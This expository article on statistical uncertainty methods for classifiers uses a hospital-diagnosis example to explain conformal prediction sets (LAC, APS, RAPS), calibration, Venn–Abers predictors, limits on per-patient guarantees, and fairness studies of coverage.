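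With the miscalibrated model, the next-highest numbers are 0.06 and 0.04, for B and C among the easy patients. Adding them brings coverage only to 75 percent. B enters the list for the hard patients only when the cut-off drops to 0.02. Coverage is then 93 percent, but the average set size is 2.5.

So the second model's sets are still valid but much less useful. A doctor who trusted its 0.97 would be wrong about half of the hard patients.

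Miscalibration doesn't change the prediction sets if the model distorts all its probabilities by the same increasing function, because the sets depend only on the order of the scores. The second model's miscalibration made its sets worse because it got the order wrong between patients.

### LAC, APS and RAPS

Any score gives valid coverage, so users choose one for the kind of sets it produces. Three are common in classification.

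**LAC**, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", is the score 1 − p used in the examples so far. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, LAC gives the smallest average set size for a given marginal coverage, because each label adds one to a set's size and adds its own probability to the coverage. The way to reach 90 percent coverage with the fewest labels is therefore to take the most probable labels across all patients, regardless of which patient each label belongs to.

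This can leave hard cases with less coverage than easy ones. In the hospital example, the calibrated model covered 92 percent of patients overall, but 98 percent of the easy ones and only 86 percent of the hard ones.

**APS** (adaptive prediction sets) comes from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), which aims to keep the marginal guarantee and come close to equal coverage for every combination of features. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee such equal coverage in general unless its sets are uselessly large. In a simple form of APS, a label's score is the total probability of the labels the model ranks above it. For our patient, this gives 0 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 for C. The list starts with the most probable label and adds the next most probable until the total is high enough.

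APS differs most clearly from LAC when a patient's predicted probability is spread almost evenly over ten diagnoses. A LAC threshold of 0.75 includes only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.25, so the set is empty. With an APS threshold of 0.85, the set contains nine diagnoses.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, as the model's probabilities approach the true ones, APS's prediction sets approach the smallest sets that have the same minimum coverage for every input. LAC's approach the smallest sets with the right coverage overall. Small sets and even coverage often conflict, so neither score is best for everyone.

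**RAPS** is a regularized version of APS, introduced in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020). With hundreds of labels, a model's tail of tiny probabilities is mostly noise, and APS may have to go far down the ranking to reach its total. RAPS adds a penalty to the APS score:

λ × max(0, rank of the label − k_reg).

The user picks λ and k_reg. Labels ranked below k_reg become harder to include, which discourages very large sets. The method still computes its threshold from calibration scores that include the penalty, so coverage is unaffected. RAPS is designed to produce smaller sets than APS while keeping some of its adaptiveness, but unlike the other two scores, it has no simple optimality result.

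| Score | A (0.48) | B (0.40) | C (0.12) | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.88 | Smallest average set |
| APS | 0 | 0.48 | 0.88 | Similar coverage for every patient |
| RAPS, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.08 | Fewer long lists than APS |

The numbers in different rows are on different scales, and each score needs its own threshold.

### Why an accurate model can give empty sets

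A set with no labels looks like a malfunction, but it follows from asking a good model for a high error rate.

Suppose a model picks the right diagnosis for 97 percent of patients, usually with high confidence. The clinic asks for 90 percent coverage and uses LAC. The threshold is 0.05, so a diagnosis enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.95. No patient can have two such diagnoses, so every set has one label or none. If coverage is exactly 90 percent, 10 percent of the sets miss the true diagnosis. At most 3 percent of the sets can contain a wrong label, because the model's top choice is wrong for only 3 percent of patients. At least 7 percent of patients must therefore get an empty set.

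A patient with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would be one of them. The empty set means only that every diagnosis would make the patient unusual compared with the calibration cases. The model can still give one diagnosis a high probability, as it does here with 80 percent for A.

APS can have the same problem. Its original version sometimes drops the last label at random to keep coverage from exceeding its target. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* points out that, with a model that never errs, the ideal form of this procedure would return the correct label with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise. It therefore argues that equal coverage for every input is the wrong goal when the best possible model is highly accurate, and suggests aiming for the target coverage at every set size instead.

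The clinic can easily fix this by choosing a lower error rate, closer to the model's own 3 percent, or by putting the model's top choice on every empty list. The second fix can only raise coverage, though coverage will then exceed the 90 percent the clinic asked for.

### A separate threshold for each class

Marginal coverage can hide a bad failure on a rare disease. If 5 percent of patients have disease C, a method could leave C off every list and still cover as many as 95 percent of patients.

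Class-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by giving each label its own threshold. To decide whether C belongs on a list, it compares the new patient's score for C only with the scores of calibration patients who have C. If there are n_C of them, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their scores, with k equal to (1 − α)(n_C + 1), rounded up. The earlier proof applies within each class, so

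P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new) | Y_new = y) ≥ 1 − α, for every label y.

At α = 0.1, at least 90 percent of the patients who have C will then find C on their list. (This doesn't mean that 90 percent of the patients with C on their list have it.)

Suppose the clinic has nine calibration patients with C, and the highest of their LAC scores is 0.95. Here k = 9, so C goes on the list whenever its probability is at least 0.05. Our patient's probability of C is 0.12, so C is now on the list, and the doctor who worried about missing a fatal disease sees a warning that was missing from {A, B}.

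The user can also set a different error rate for each class. Vovk uses the example of a spam filter, where hiding a genuine email usually does much more harm than letting spam through. The user could allow the prediction sets to omit "email" for 1 percent of genuine emails and "spam" for 10 percent of spam.

The drawback of setting a separate threshold for each class is the amount of data it needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that each class needs about 1/α calibration cases, and that a label with fewer is always included in the prediction set. At α = 0.1, the minimum is nine per class. If 5 percent of patients have C, the clinic needs about 180 calibration patients to expect nine with C. A task with 1,000 equally common labels needs at least 9,000 cases, and many more for stable thresholds. One proposal for tasks with many classes is to group similar classes into clusters that share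 a threshold.

Class-conditional prediction is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the user divides cases into groups by their label, their features or both, and computes a threshold for each group.

### Universality and optimality

In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show that any method offering the same guarantee with smaller sets would itself be a form of conformal prediction. This universality result was already known, but they derive it from classical statistics.

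Any n + 1 labelled cases can be written on cards and shuffled, with the first n cards serving as the calibration data and the last as the new case. The shuffled cards are exchangeable, so if a method guarantees coverage for every exchangeable distribution, its prediction set must contain the last card's label in at least a fraction 1 − α of the possible orders.

Each order gets a score of 1 if the method misses the last label and 0 if it doesn't. At most a fraction α of the orders score 1. The p-value of a permutation test is the share of orders that score at least as high as the observed one. If the method misses the label in the observed order, this share is at most α, so the test rejects the label. Otherwise the share is 1, so the test keeps it. The labels the test keeps are therefore exactly those in the original method's set, which makes the method a general form of conformal prediction.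 If the method also ignores the order of the calibration cases, it is conformal prediction in the usual form.

The theorem assumes a method is valid for all exchangeable data. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a key step of the proof fails if the method only has to be valid for independent draws from one distribution, so the theorem does not rule out other methods in that case.

Universality does not make every conformal method good, since a program that prints every label for everybody also counts as one. The paper's optimality theorem identifies the best. For any distribution in which every label is always possible, and for any number of calibration cases, the smallest average set among all valid methods comes from conformal prediction with the score

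s(x, y) = 1 / P(Y = y | X = x),

with ties broken at random. Since only the order of scores matters, and 1/p puts labels in the same order as 1 − p, this is LAC with the true probabilities.

The proof treats a prediction set as the result of a series of tests, one for each label. Rejecting the true label is a false alarm, and the coverage guarantee limits how often that happens. Keeping a label drawn at random is a missed detection, and the average set size is the rate of missed detections multiplied by the number of labels. The smallest sets therefore come from the test with the fewest missed detections for a given false-alarm rate. Neyman and Pearson solved the problem of finding such a test in 1933.

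This result holds at any sample size, whereas most earlier results of this kind described what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Tibshirani and colleagues credit two recent papers with closely related theorems and do not present the result as new.

Nobody has the true probabilities in practice, so the theorem mainly describes an ideal to aim for. The closer a model's probabilities are to the true ones, the closer its LAC sets should be to the smallest possible size.

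## The case for using both

Suppose that every patient at a clinic has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and nothing in their scans helps to tell who has it. With enough data, a calibrated model can estimate that chance with almost no error. Prediction sets with 90 percent coverage must still list both "ill" and "healthy" for at least 80 percent of the patients, however much data the clinic collects. Gupta and colleagues use a case like this to distinguish estimating how often such patients are ill from giving a set that contains each patient's actual condition.

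Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, call conformal prediction and calibrated probabilities complementary and think that critical applications need both. Other researchers have tried to build one from the other.

### Venn–Abers predictors

Conformal prediction tries out each label on a new case, and Venn–Abers predictors do the same with isotonic regression. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn–Abers Predictors*, introduced them for yes-or-no questions. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, describe a faster "inductive" version that trains the model only once:

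1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and keep the rest as calibration data.
2. Compute the model's score for each calibration case and for the new case.
3. Add the new case to the calibration data with the label 0 and fit isotonic regression. The fitted value at the new case is p0.
4. Change the new case's label to 1 and fit again. The fitted value is now p1.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a patient has disease C, and the model's score for C is 0.12. The clinic has ten calibration patients, four of whom have C (label 1).

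| Score | Label | Fit with new label 0 | Fit with new label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **0.12 (new)** | **?** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the new patient is labelled 0, they fall in a pool of four patients, one of whom has C, so p0 is 0.25. If they are labelled 1, half of the patients in their pool have C, so p1 is 0.50. Ordinary isotonic regression on the ten calibration patients would have given 0.33, without showing how much one more patient could change that estimate.

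The guarantee concerns the number that goes with the true label. Write Y for that label and P_Y for the corresponding member of the pair. If all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then

P(Y = 1 | P_Y = p) = p, for every value p that can occur.

The proof resembles the one for conformal coverage. If we know all eleven patients and their true labels, but not which patient is the new one, each is equally likely to be the new one. Isotonic regression gives every patient in a pool the average label of that pool, so half of the patients with a fitted value of 0.50 have C. If the new patient's fitted value is 0.50, the chance that this patient has C is therefore also 0.50.

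One of the two numbers is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't tell which without knowing the diagnosis. The guarantee also doesn't mean that this patient's own chance of having C is between 0.25 and 0.50. Even a useless predictor can satisfy it, such as one that ignores the scans and gives every patient the pair 4/11 and 5/11, based on the four cases among ten patients.

The gap between p0 and p1 measures how much the answer depends on a single unknown label. If our patient had instead joined a pool of 99 patients, 12 of whom had C, and the pool had been the same with either label, the pair would have been 0.12 and 0.13. Vovk and Petej's original version retrains the model with each label, so its gap also reflects how much one label changes the model. A very flexible model that relies on a few similar cases can produce a wide gap even with a huge dataset.

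Many uses require a single number. Vovk and colleagues choose the p for which the extra log loss, compared with the correct member of the pair, is the same whichever label turns out to be true:

ln(p1 / p) = ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p)), which gives p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

For our patient that is 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40, and the extra loss is 0.22 whichever outcome occurs. The merged number no longer has the guarantee, because the theorem covers only whichever of p0 and p1 matches the outcome. But it avoids the unjustified probabilities of 0 and 1 that isotonic regression can give. With six calibration patients who don't have C, the merged number cannot fall below 1/8.

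Vovk and colleagues found that merged predictions did well in experiments. Vovk and Petej still advise against replacing the pair of probabilities with a merged one in practice, because the gap between the two gives the user some information about how uncertain the prediction is. They merged their own pairs only to compare their method with others.

### Confidence intervals for probabilities

A confidence interval for a probability would contain the frequency of the disease among patients with the same score, with probability at least 1 − α. A Venn–Abers pair looks like such an interval but lacks this guarantee. Gupta and colleagues worked out how confidence intervals of this kind relate to calibration and to prediction sets for yes-or-no questions.

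Valid intervals and calibrated probabilities are nearly equivalent. If a model's reported probability is within ε of the true frequency with probability at least 1 − α, then the reported probability plus or minus ε is a valid interval. Conversely, a model that reports the midpoints of valid intervals is calibrated to within half the width of the widest one.

If no two patients ever have exactly the same score, an interval that is valid for every possible distribution must contain the patient's actual outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. The interval can therefore also serve as a prediction set.

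To see why, imagine a registry of a million patients, each with a different score, and draw both the calibration patients and the new one from it. Within the registry, the frequency of illness at a given score is the outcome of the one patient with that score, so a valid interval has to contain that outcome. A small sample from a huge registry looks just like a sample from the wider population, so the interval must contain the outcome there as well.

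For the disease with a 50 percent chance, the ideal interval is the point 0.50, but a distribution-free 90 percent interval must reach 0 or 1 for at least 90 percent of patients. Gupta and colleagues deduce that for some distributions the average width is at least 0.5 − α, or 0.4 for a 90 percent interval, however much data there is. The limit applies to Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration because they give different scores different probabilities. None of them can guarantee a margin below 0.2 at 90 percent confidence for every distribution.

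Binning escapes the limit because many patients share each output. For B bins, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α the true frequency in every bin lies within

√(2V·ln(3B/α) / N) + 3·ln(3B/α) / N

of the observed one, where N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and 1,000 cases in a bin where 12 percent have C, the margin is 0.052. They recommend some form of binning as the last step of calibration, even after a smooth method. A clinic that follows this advice and also runs conformal prediction gets distribution-free guarantees for both its probabilities and its sets.

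### From p-values to probabilities

In *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (2014), Vovk, Petej and Fedorova turn conformal p-values into probabilities, which are easier to combine with the losses from mistakes. They compute the p-values separately within each class.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have C. Among those 100, the p-values for C are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about ten fall in each tenth of the range. The other 900 patients mostly have low p-values. If 600 patients in all have a p-value below 0.1, about 10 in 600 of them have C, or 1.7 percent. If 40 patients have a p-value between 0.4 and 0.5, the figure is 10 in 40, or 25 percent. In general,

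probability of C at p-value p ≈ D / g(p),

where D is the share of patients with C and g is the density of the p-values for C among all patients. The clinic can estimate g from patients without a diagnosis.

This recovers each patient's probability only if the p-values rank patients in the same order as their true probabilities, which requires a nearly ideal score. The algorithm assumes that g falls as p rises, and it sets D so that a p-value of 1 becomes a probability of 1. The resulting probabilities for the different labels may not add up to 1, and in the experiments they didn't, so the last step rescales them.

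The conversion loses the automatic validity of conformal prediction, as noted in the paper. In its 2014 test on handwritten digits, the converted probabilities had a log loss of 0.050, against 0.064 for a support-vector machine with Platt scaling. But they came from a different classifier, based on nearest neighbours, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the conversion.

### Does calibrating first make the sets better?

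In 2024 two groups found that applying temperature scaling before conformal prediction usually enlarged APS and RAPS sets and made little difference to LAC sets. One might expect calibration to shrink prediction sets, because LAC gives the smallest sets when a model's probabilities are the true ones. Several other conformal studies applied temperature scaling without checking its effect.

Dabah and Tirer tested six image networks at 90 percent coverage. Besides set size, they measured how far coverage was from 90 percent in the classes with the largest deviations (the top 5 percent of classes). The arrows show the change from before temperature scaling to after it:

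| Network and data | Score | Average set size | Class-coverage gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | LAC | 1.95 → 1.92 | 23.1 → 23.9 |
| | APS | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| | RAPS | 2.71 → 4.30 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | LAC | 1.62 → 1.57 | 13.9 → 12.9 |
| | APS | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| | RAPS | 2.88 → 4.96 | 11.7 → 7.9 |

Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90 percent throughout, as expected from the theorem. APS and RAPS covered the worst classes better after scaling, but their sets were larger. The increase was spread across many pictures rather than a few extreme ones. For the CIFAR-100 network, about a third of the pictures got larger sets and about half kept the same size. On CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark with ten classes, the networks were about 95 percent accurate and set sizes hardly changed.

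APS sets can grow when a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Suppose a typical picture has one label at 0.81 and 19 others at 0.01 each, and the APS threshold is 0.8. The second label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it, 0.81, which exceeds the threshold, so the set contains only the first label. An exaggerated temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.32 and raises the others to 0.036 each. If the threshold stayed at 0.8, the set would now have 15 labels.

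The threshold falls as the temperature rises, as Dabah and Tirer prove for temperatures above 1. But the threshold depends mostly on hard pictures, whose probabilities are already spread out, so a higher temperature changes them little. If ten labels each have a probability of 0.1, it doesn't change them at all. The threshold therefore tends to fall too little to offset the flattening of typical pictures' probabilities.

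LAC sets depend only on the order of the probabilities across all cases and labels, and rescaling with a single temperature changes that order little. With two labels, it doesn't change the order at all, so the sets stay the same.

Other calibration methods have the same effect as temperature scaling. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tried six calibration methods on a CIFAR-100 network, two of which act during training. All six lowered the ECE, from 8.8 percent to between 3.0 and 4.4 percent, but they also enlarged the APS sets, from an average of 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. The study found no clear effect on LAC.

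Xi and colleagues regard the larger sets as a defect and propose choosing the temperature to make the sets small, by minimising the gap between the conformal threshold and the true label's score. Dabah and Tirer's results suggest a drawback, because lower temperatures gave APS and RAPS smaller sets but less even coverage across classes. They advise using one temperature for the probabilities that the user sees and another for the sets, chosen according to how much the user cares about set size and class coverage. Neither temperature changes the ranking of labels within a case, so an APS set that includes a diagnosis also includes every diagnosis that the doctor sees ranked above it.

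Dabah and Tirer tested only overconfident networks. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident need a temperature below 1. Calibrating them should have the opposite effect, making APS sets smaller and class coverage less even.

### Calibration that reorders cases

Calibration can improve LAC sets only if it changes which cases look more certain than others. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) does this for ensembles, which average the probabilities of several models. An ensemble can be uncertain because every model is uncertain or because confident models disagree. Ordinary temperature scaling of the average can't distinguish these cases.

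JUCAL divides every model's logits by c1, which acts as a temperature, and multiplies each model's difference from the ensemble's mean logits by c2. It then applies softmax and averages the results. It searches for the c1 and c2 that give the lowest log loss on the calibration data.

In an example with two models and a yes-or-no question, each model outputs one logit, which the sigmoid turns into a probability. For one patient both logits are 1.5, and the average probability is 0.82. For another they are 4 and 1, and the average is 0.86, so the second prediction looks more certain. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 2, the second patient's logits become 5.5 and −0.5, and the average drops to 0.69. The first patient's average stays at 0.82 because the models agree.

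Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set. JUCAL made prediction sets up to 20 percent smaller at the same coverage, which was 99 percent for most tasks. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities improved log loss but rarely reduced set size. Scaling each model before averaging also produced smaller sets, so not all of the gain requires JUCAL's second number. Heiss and colleagues point out that cutting the average set size from 1.2 to 1.1 could halve the cost of review if a person must review every case whose set has more than one label.

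### Are conformal sets a probability distribution?

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that conformal sets, even when computed at every error rate, generally don't define a single probability distribution. The sets don't determine how to divide probability among the outcomes, so the user has to add a rule for doing so.

A natural rule for numerical outcomes is that, after n measurements, the next is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 intervals they divide the number line into. After two blood-pressure readings, for example, the chances that the third falls below both, between them or above both are each one-third. Harold Jeffreys proposed the rule for two measurements in 1939, and the statistician Bruce Hill later extended it to any number.

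The rule is consistent for any single n, but problems arise when someone uses it as a belief to update after each new measurement. Datta and colleagues use a 1975 result to show that no ordinary probability distribution over an infinite exchangeable sequence has all these one-step predictions as its conditional probabilities. A looser definition of probability allows them, but then some event has a lower overall probability than it has in each of a set of cases that together cover every possibility. An opponent can then offer bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

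Their other main objection is that a patient's conformal set can depend on who else attends the hospital. In the earlier hospital example, where half the patients were easy to diagnose, the calibrated model gave the hard patients the set {A, B}. If 90 percent of patients were easy to diagnose, listing only A for everybody would cover 93 percent of all patients, so the hard patients would get {A} even though their probabilities had not changed.

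Datta and colleagues stress that neither objection affects the coverage guarantee. The betting argument applies only to someone who converts the sets into probabilities and keeps updating them, not to a doctor who uses a set as a list of diagnoses to consider. Temperature scaling, like conformal prediction, can depend on the mix of patients. Two hospitals with different mixes may get different temperatures when each fits the same model to its own patients, unless the model's probabilities were already correct.

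Datta and colleagues recommend using a probability model for anything that a later step will update or reuse, and adding a conformal set at the end as a check. Bayes' rule is enough to update our patient's probability of C after a blood test, but no such rule exists for updating the set {A, B}. To issue a new set that accounts for the blood test, the clinic needs calibration patients who have also had the test.

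## What each guarantee says about one person or one group

Suppose our patient hears that the diagnosis is A or B and asks how sure the doctor is. The doctor could quote the 90 percent coverage of the prediction sets or the 88 percent that the calibrated probabilities give. Both figures are averages over many patients, and either can be far from the true rate among patients like this one.

### Averages that hide a group

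Take a hospital where 90 percent of patients belong to one group and 10 percent to another. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94 percent of the larger group and 54 percent of the smaller one, the marginal coverage is

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90.

The hospital gets exactly the overall coverage it asked for, but nearly half of the patients in the smaller group get a list that omits their disease.

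In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can have 95 percent coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is slightly above 95 percent.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports coverage by class on a public collection of skin-lesion images. Overall coverage met the guarantee, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. Class-conditional thresholds would correct this for melanoma, but not for an age group with low coverage.

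Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives every patient a 20 percent probability of disease C, when half of them have a risk of 5 percent and the other half 35 percent. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 20 percent of all patients have C. A clinic that counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 3 would test only patients whose probability is above 25 percent. With this model, it would test nobody and miss 20 cases per 100 patients, for a total harm of 60. Testing only the high-risk half would reduce the harm to 40.

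A model that distinguished the two halves would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.275 instead of 0.32. The better model therefore gets a better score under a proper scoring rule, but that score can't show whether either half still contains a hidden group.

Real medical models use many features, so they rarely fail this badly. But *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* warns that many are developed on datasets that are too small, which makes their estimates for individuals very uncertain. Most of these models report one number per patient, and the article recommends also showing its uncertainty.

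### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each patient

A guarantee for each individual would be conditional coverage for every possible set of features x:

P(Y_new ∈ C(x) | X_new = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x.

Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful method can promise this for every distribution of data. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. Tibshirani and colleagues give a version for K labels. If the exact features x have zero probability of recurring, the set for x must contain at least (1 − α) × K labels on average. With three diagnoses and α = 0.1, that is 2.7 diagnoses. A program that ignored the patient and listed all three diagnoses 90 percent of the time and none otherwise would do equally well.

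The proof compares two worlds. Suppose our patient's features include blood values measured so finely that no calibration patient has exactly the same values. The second world is identical to ours except that patients with exactly these features have A, B or C with equal probability. The calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same sets for our patient.

In the second world, a set with m of the three labels contains the true one with probability m/3, so m must average at least 2.7 to reach 90 percent coverage. Since nothing in the method's input distinguishes the two worlds, its sets must be this large on average in ours too, even if patients like this one nearly always have A.

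Assuming that similar patients have similar risks rules out the second world, as with the earlier limits on calibration. Stronger assumptions can give exact coverage for each individual. Tibshirani and colleagues point to the textbook prediction interval for linear regression, which has the right coverage at every x if the relationship is linear and the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. The impossibility result also doesn't apply if the features, such as sex and age band, take only a few values, because the calibration data then contain many patients with the same x.

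Neither conformal prediction nor calibrated probabilities can provide a useful guarantee for one patient without assumptions about the distribution. The earlier limit on confidence intervals showed this for probabilities, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites three papers with similar impossibility results.

Conformal prediction can keep the error rate at or below a chosen limit in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, if it runs at a low enough overall error rate. With δ = 0.1, a hospital that wants an error rate of at most 10 percent in every such group can run it at 1 percent. Even if all the errors fall in one group with a tenth of the patients, the error rate there is 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent. The prediction sets would be very large, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

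A guarantee for every group is hard to achieve because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people. If all patients have different features, one possible group contains everyone whose prediction set omits the true label, plus enough others to make up a tenth of the population. Keeping the error rate in that group to 10 percent requires an overall error rate of at most 1 percent.

### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

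Patients would usually want coverage among people like themselves rather than among an arbitrary collection of strangers. Useful guarantees are possible if the user names a limited number of groups beforehand. Mondrian conformal prediction provides these guarantees for groups that don't overlap, such as age bands.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extended this to overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60 and smokers. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α for every x if and only if

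E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0, for every function f,

where 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if it doesn't. The function f acts as a weight on each patient. If f is 1 for everybody, the equation describes marginal coverage, and if f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it describes coverage among women. Requiring the equation for every f is impossible, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for weights built from the chosen groups.

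Their method sets each patient's threshold by adding up an amount for each group the patient belongs to. The threshold might start at 0.70 for everyone and increase by 0.08 for women and 0.05 for people over 60, so a 70-year-old woman would have a threshold of 0.83. The method fits these amounts to the calibration scores and a trial score for the new patient, much as full conformal prediction tries out labels.

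With M groups and n calibration cases, the coverage in each group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + M / ((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

The upper bound shows what this costs in data. With 999 calibration patients and ten groups, the coverage in a group with 10 percent of the patients could be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. The guarantee still holds, but the sets may be much larger than necessary. Limiting the excess to one percentage point takes about 10,000 calibration patients, compared with 99 for marginal coverage. (A randomised version of the method has exactly 90 percent coverage in every group at any sample size.)

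Coverage is also less stable in small groups. The long-run coverage of a Mondrian group has a standard deviation of three percentage points with 99 calibration patients and just under one with 999.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* notes a debate about whether a clinic with that much labelled data should use it to improve the classifier instead. A better classifier might well help the badly served group more than a longer list would.

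These methods protect only groups that someone has specified, and multicalibration has the same limitation for probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't rely on named groups and instead aims for approximately equal coverage across levels of the classifier's confidence and ranks of the true label. The goal is to avoid sets that reach 90 percent coverage overall by including the true label in easy cases and missing it in those where a clinician most needs help.

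### The dispute over "personalised" uncertainty

In 2023, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues recommended conformal prediction to doctors in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. They argued that a model built for average accuracy isn't a reliable basis for answering a patient who asks "Are you sure?". A model might give a 95 percent probability that a headache is a migraine, but they considered this number only heuristic. They said conformal prediction turns it into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual", given as a shortlist of diagnoses for that patient.

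In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) identified the misconception that building a prediction set from a patient's own features turns average coverage into a guarantee for that patient. Hullman and colleagues repeated this criticism in 2025. Hullman also criticised the opposite mistake of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one has only marginal coverage.

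The closest thing to a reply is *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four from the 2023 article. They write that the sets are specific to each individual but the guarantee "is only marginal", and they call guarantees for specific individuals the field's ultimate goal. This concedes Hullman's main point, although they may not be responding to her, since the paper grew out of workshops in 2022 and 2023.

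Hullman is right about the guarantee. The 2023 article criticizes the model's probabilities too harshly. A conformal set gets all its patient-specific information from those probabilities, so if 0.48 is only heuristic for our patient, the set {A, B} is too.

Banerji and colleagues also wrote that the list will be long if the model is unsure or overconfident. In the earlier hospital example, overconfidence about the hard patients made lists longer, but only for the easy patients.

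With a good model, harder cases still tend to get longer lists, so a doctor can reasonably treat a long list as a reason to order another test. In the comments on Hullman's post, a reader suggested saying that a particular case can't be classified at the desired level of confidence. Hullman thought that was fine, as long as nobody took it to mean that the true probability for that case was known.

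The stronger wording still appears. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, describe the coverage guarantee as marginal but add that the method provides "a confidence bound for each patient".

### Does equal coverage lead to equal outcomes?

If marginal coverage can neglect a group, a natural remedy is to require the same coverage in every group. Researchers proposed this fairness standard, called Equalized Coverage, in 2020, and many adopted it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether Equalized Coverage makes people who use the prediction sets equally accurate for every group, in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

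The hospital example shows why it might not. The calibrated model covered 98 percent of the easy patients with {A} and 86 percent of the hard ones with {A, B}. Raising coverage for the hard patients to 90 percent leaves the easy patients with a single, nearly always correct answer, but it means adding C to the hard patients' lists, which then contain every diagnosis and don't help the doctor.

Cresswell and colleagues ran pre-registered randomised trials with 600 online participants, 200 for each of three tasks. The tasks were to name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options; to name an occupation from a short biography; and to identify the emotion in a recorded voice. For each task, 50 people worked without help and the other 150 each saw one of three kinds of prediction set, 50 people per kind, all aiming for 90 percent coverage. The first kind used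 a single conformal threshold, the second used a separate threshold for each group, and the third, called average-k, fixed the average set size instead of the error rate. Everyone answered 50 test questions.

For each group, the researchers divided the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without them. The last column of the table divides the largest of these ratios by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally. The arrows show the change from a single threshold to separate ones.

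| Task | Groups | Largest coverage gap, in points | Largest gap in average set size | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Four age categories | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | Women, men | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | Women, men | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefit less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.91, so participants did worse with these sets than with no help, although there was too little data for that result to be statistically significant. For photographs of younger people, the odds ratio rose from 1.34 to 1.37.

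Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead, because unequal set sizes were associated with unequal benefits across their experiments. In the biographies task, however, the average size of the average-k sets differed by only 0.01 between women and men, but the inequality of benefit was 1.34, about as high as with separate thresholds. The case against relying on equal coverage is therefore stronger than the case for equal set size.

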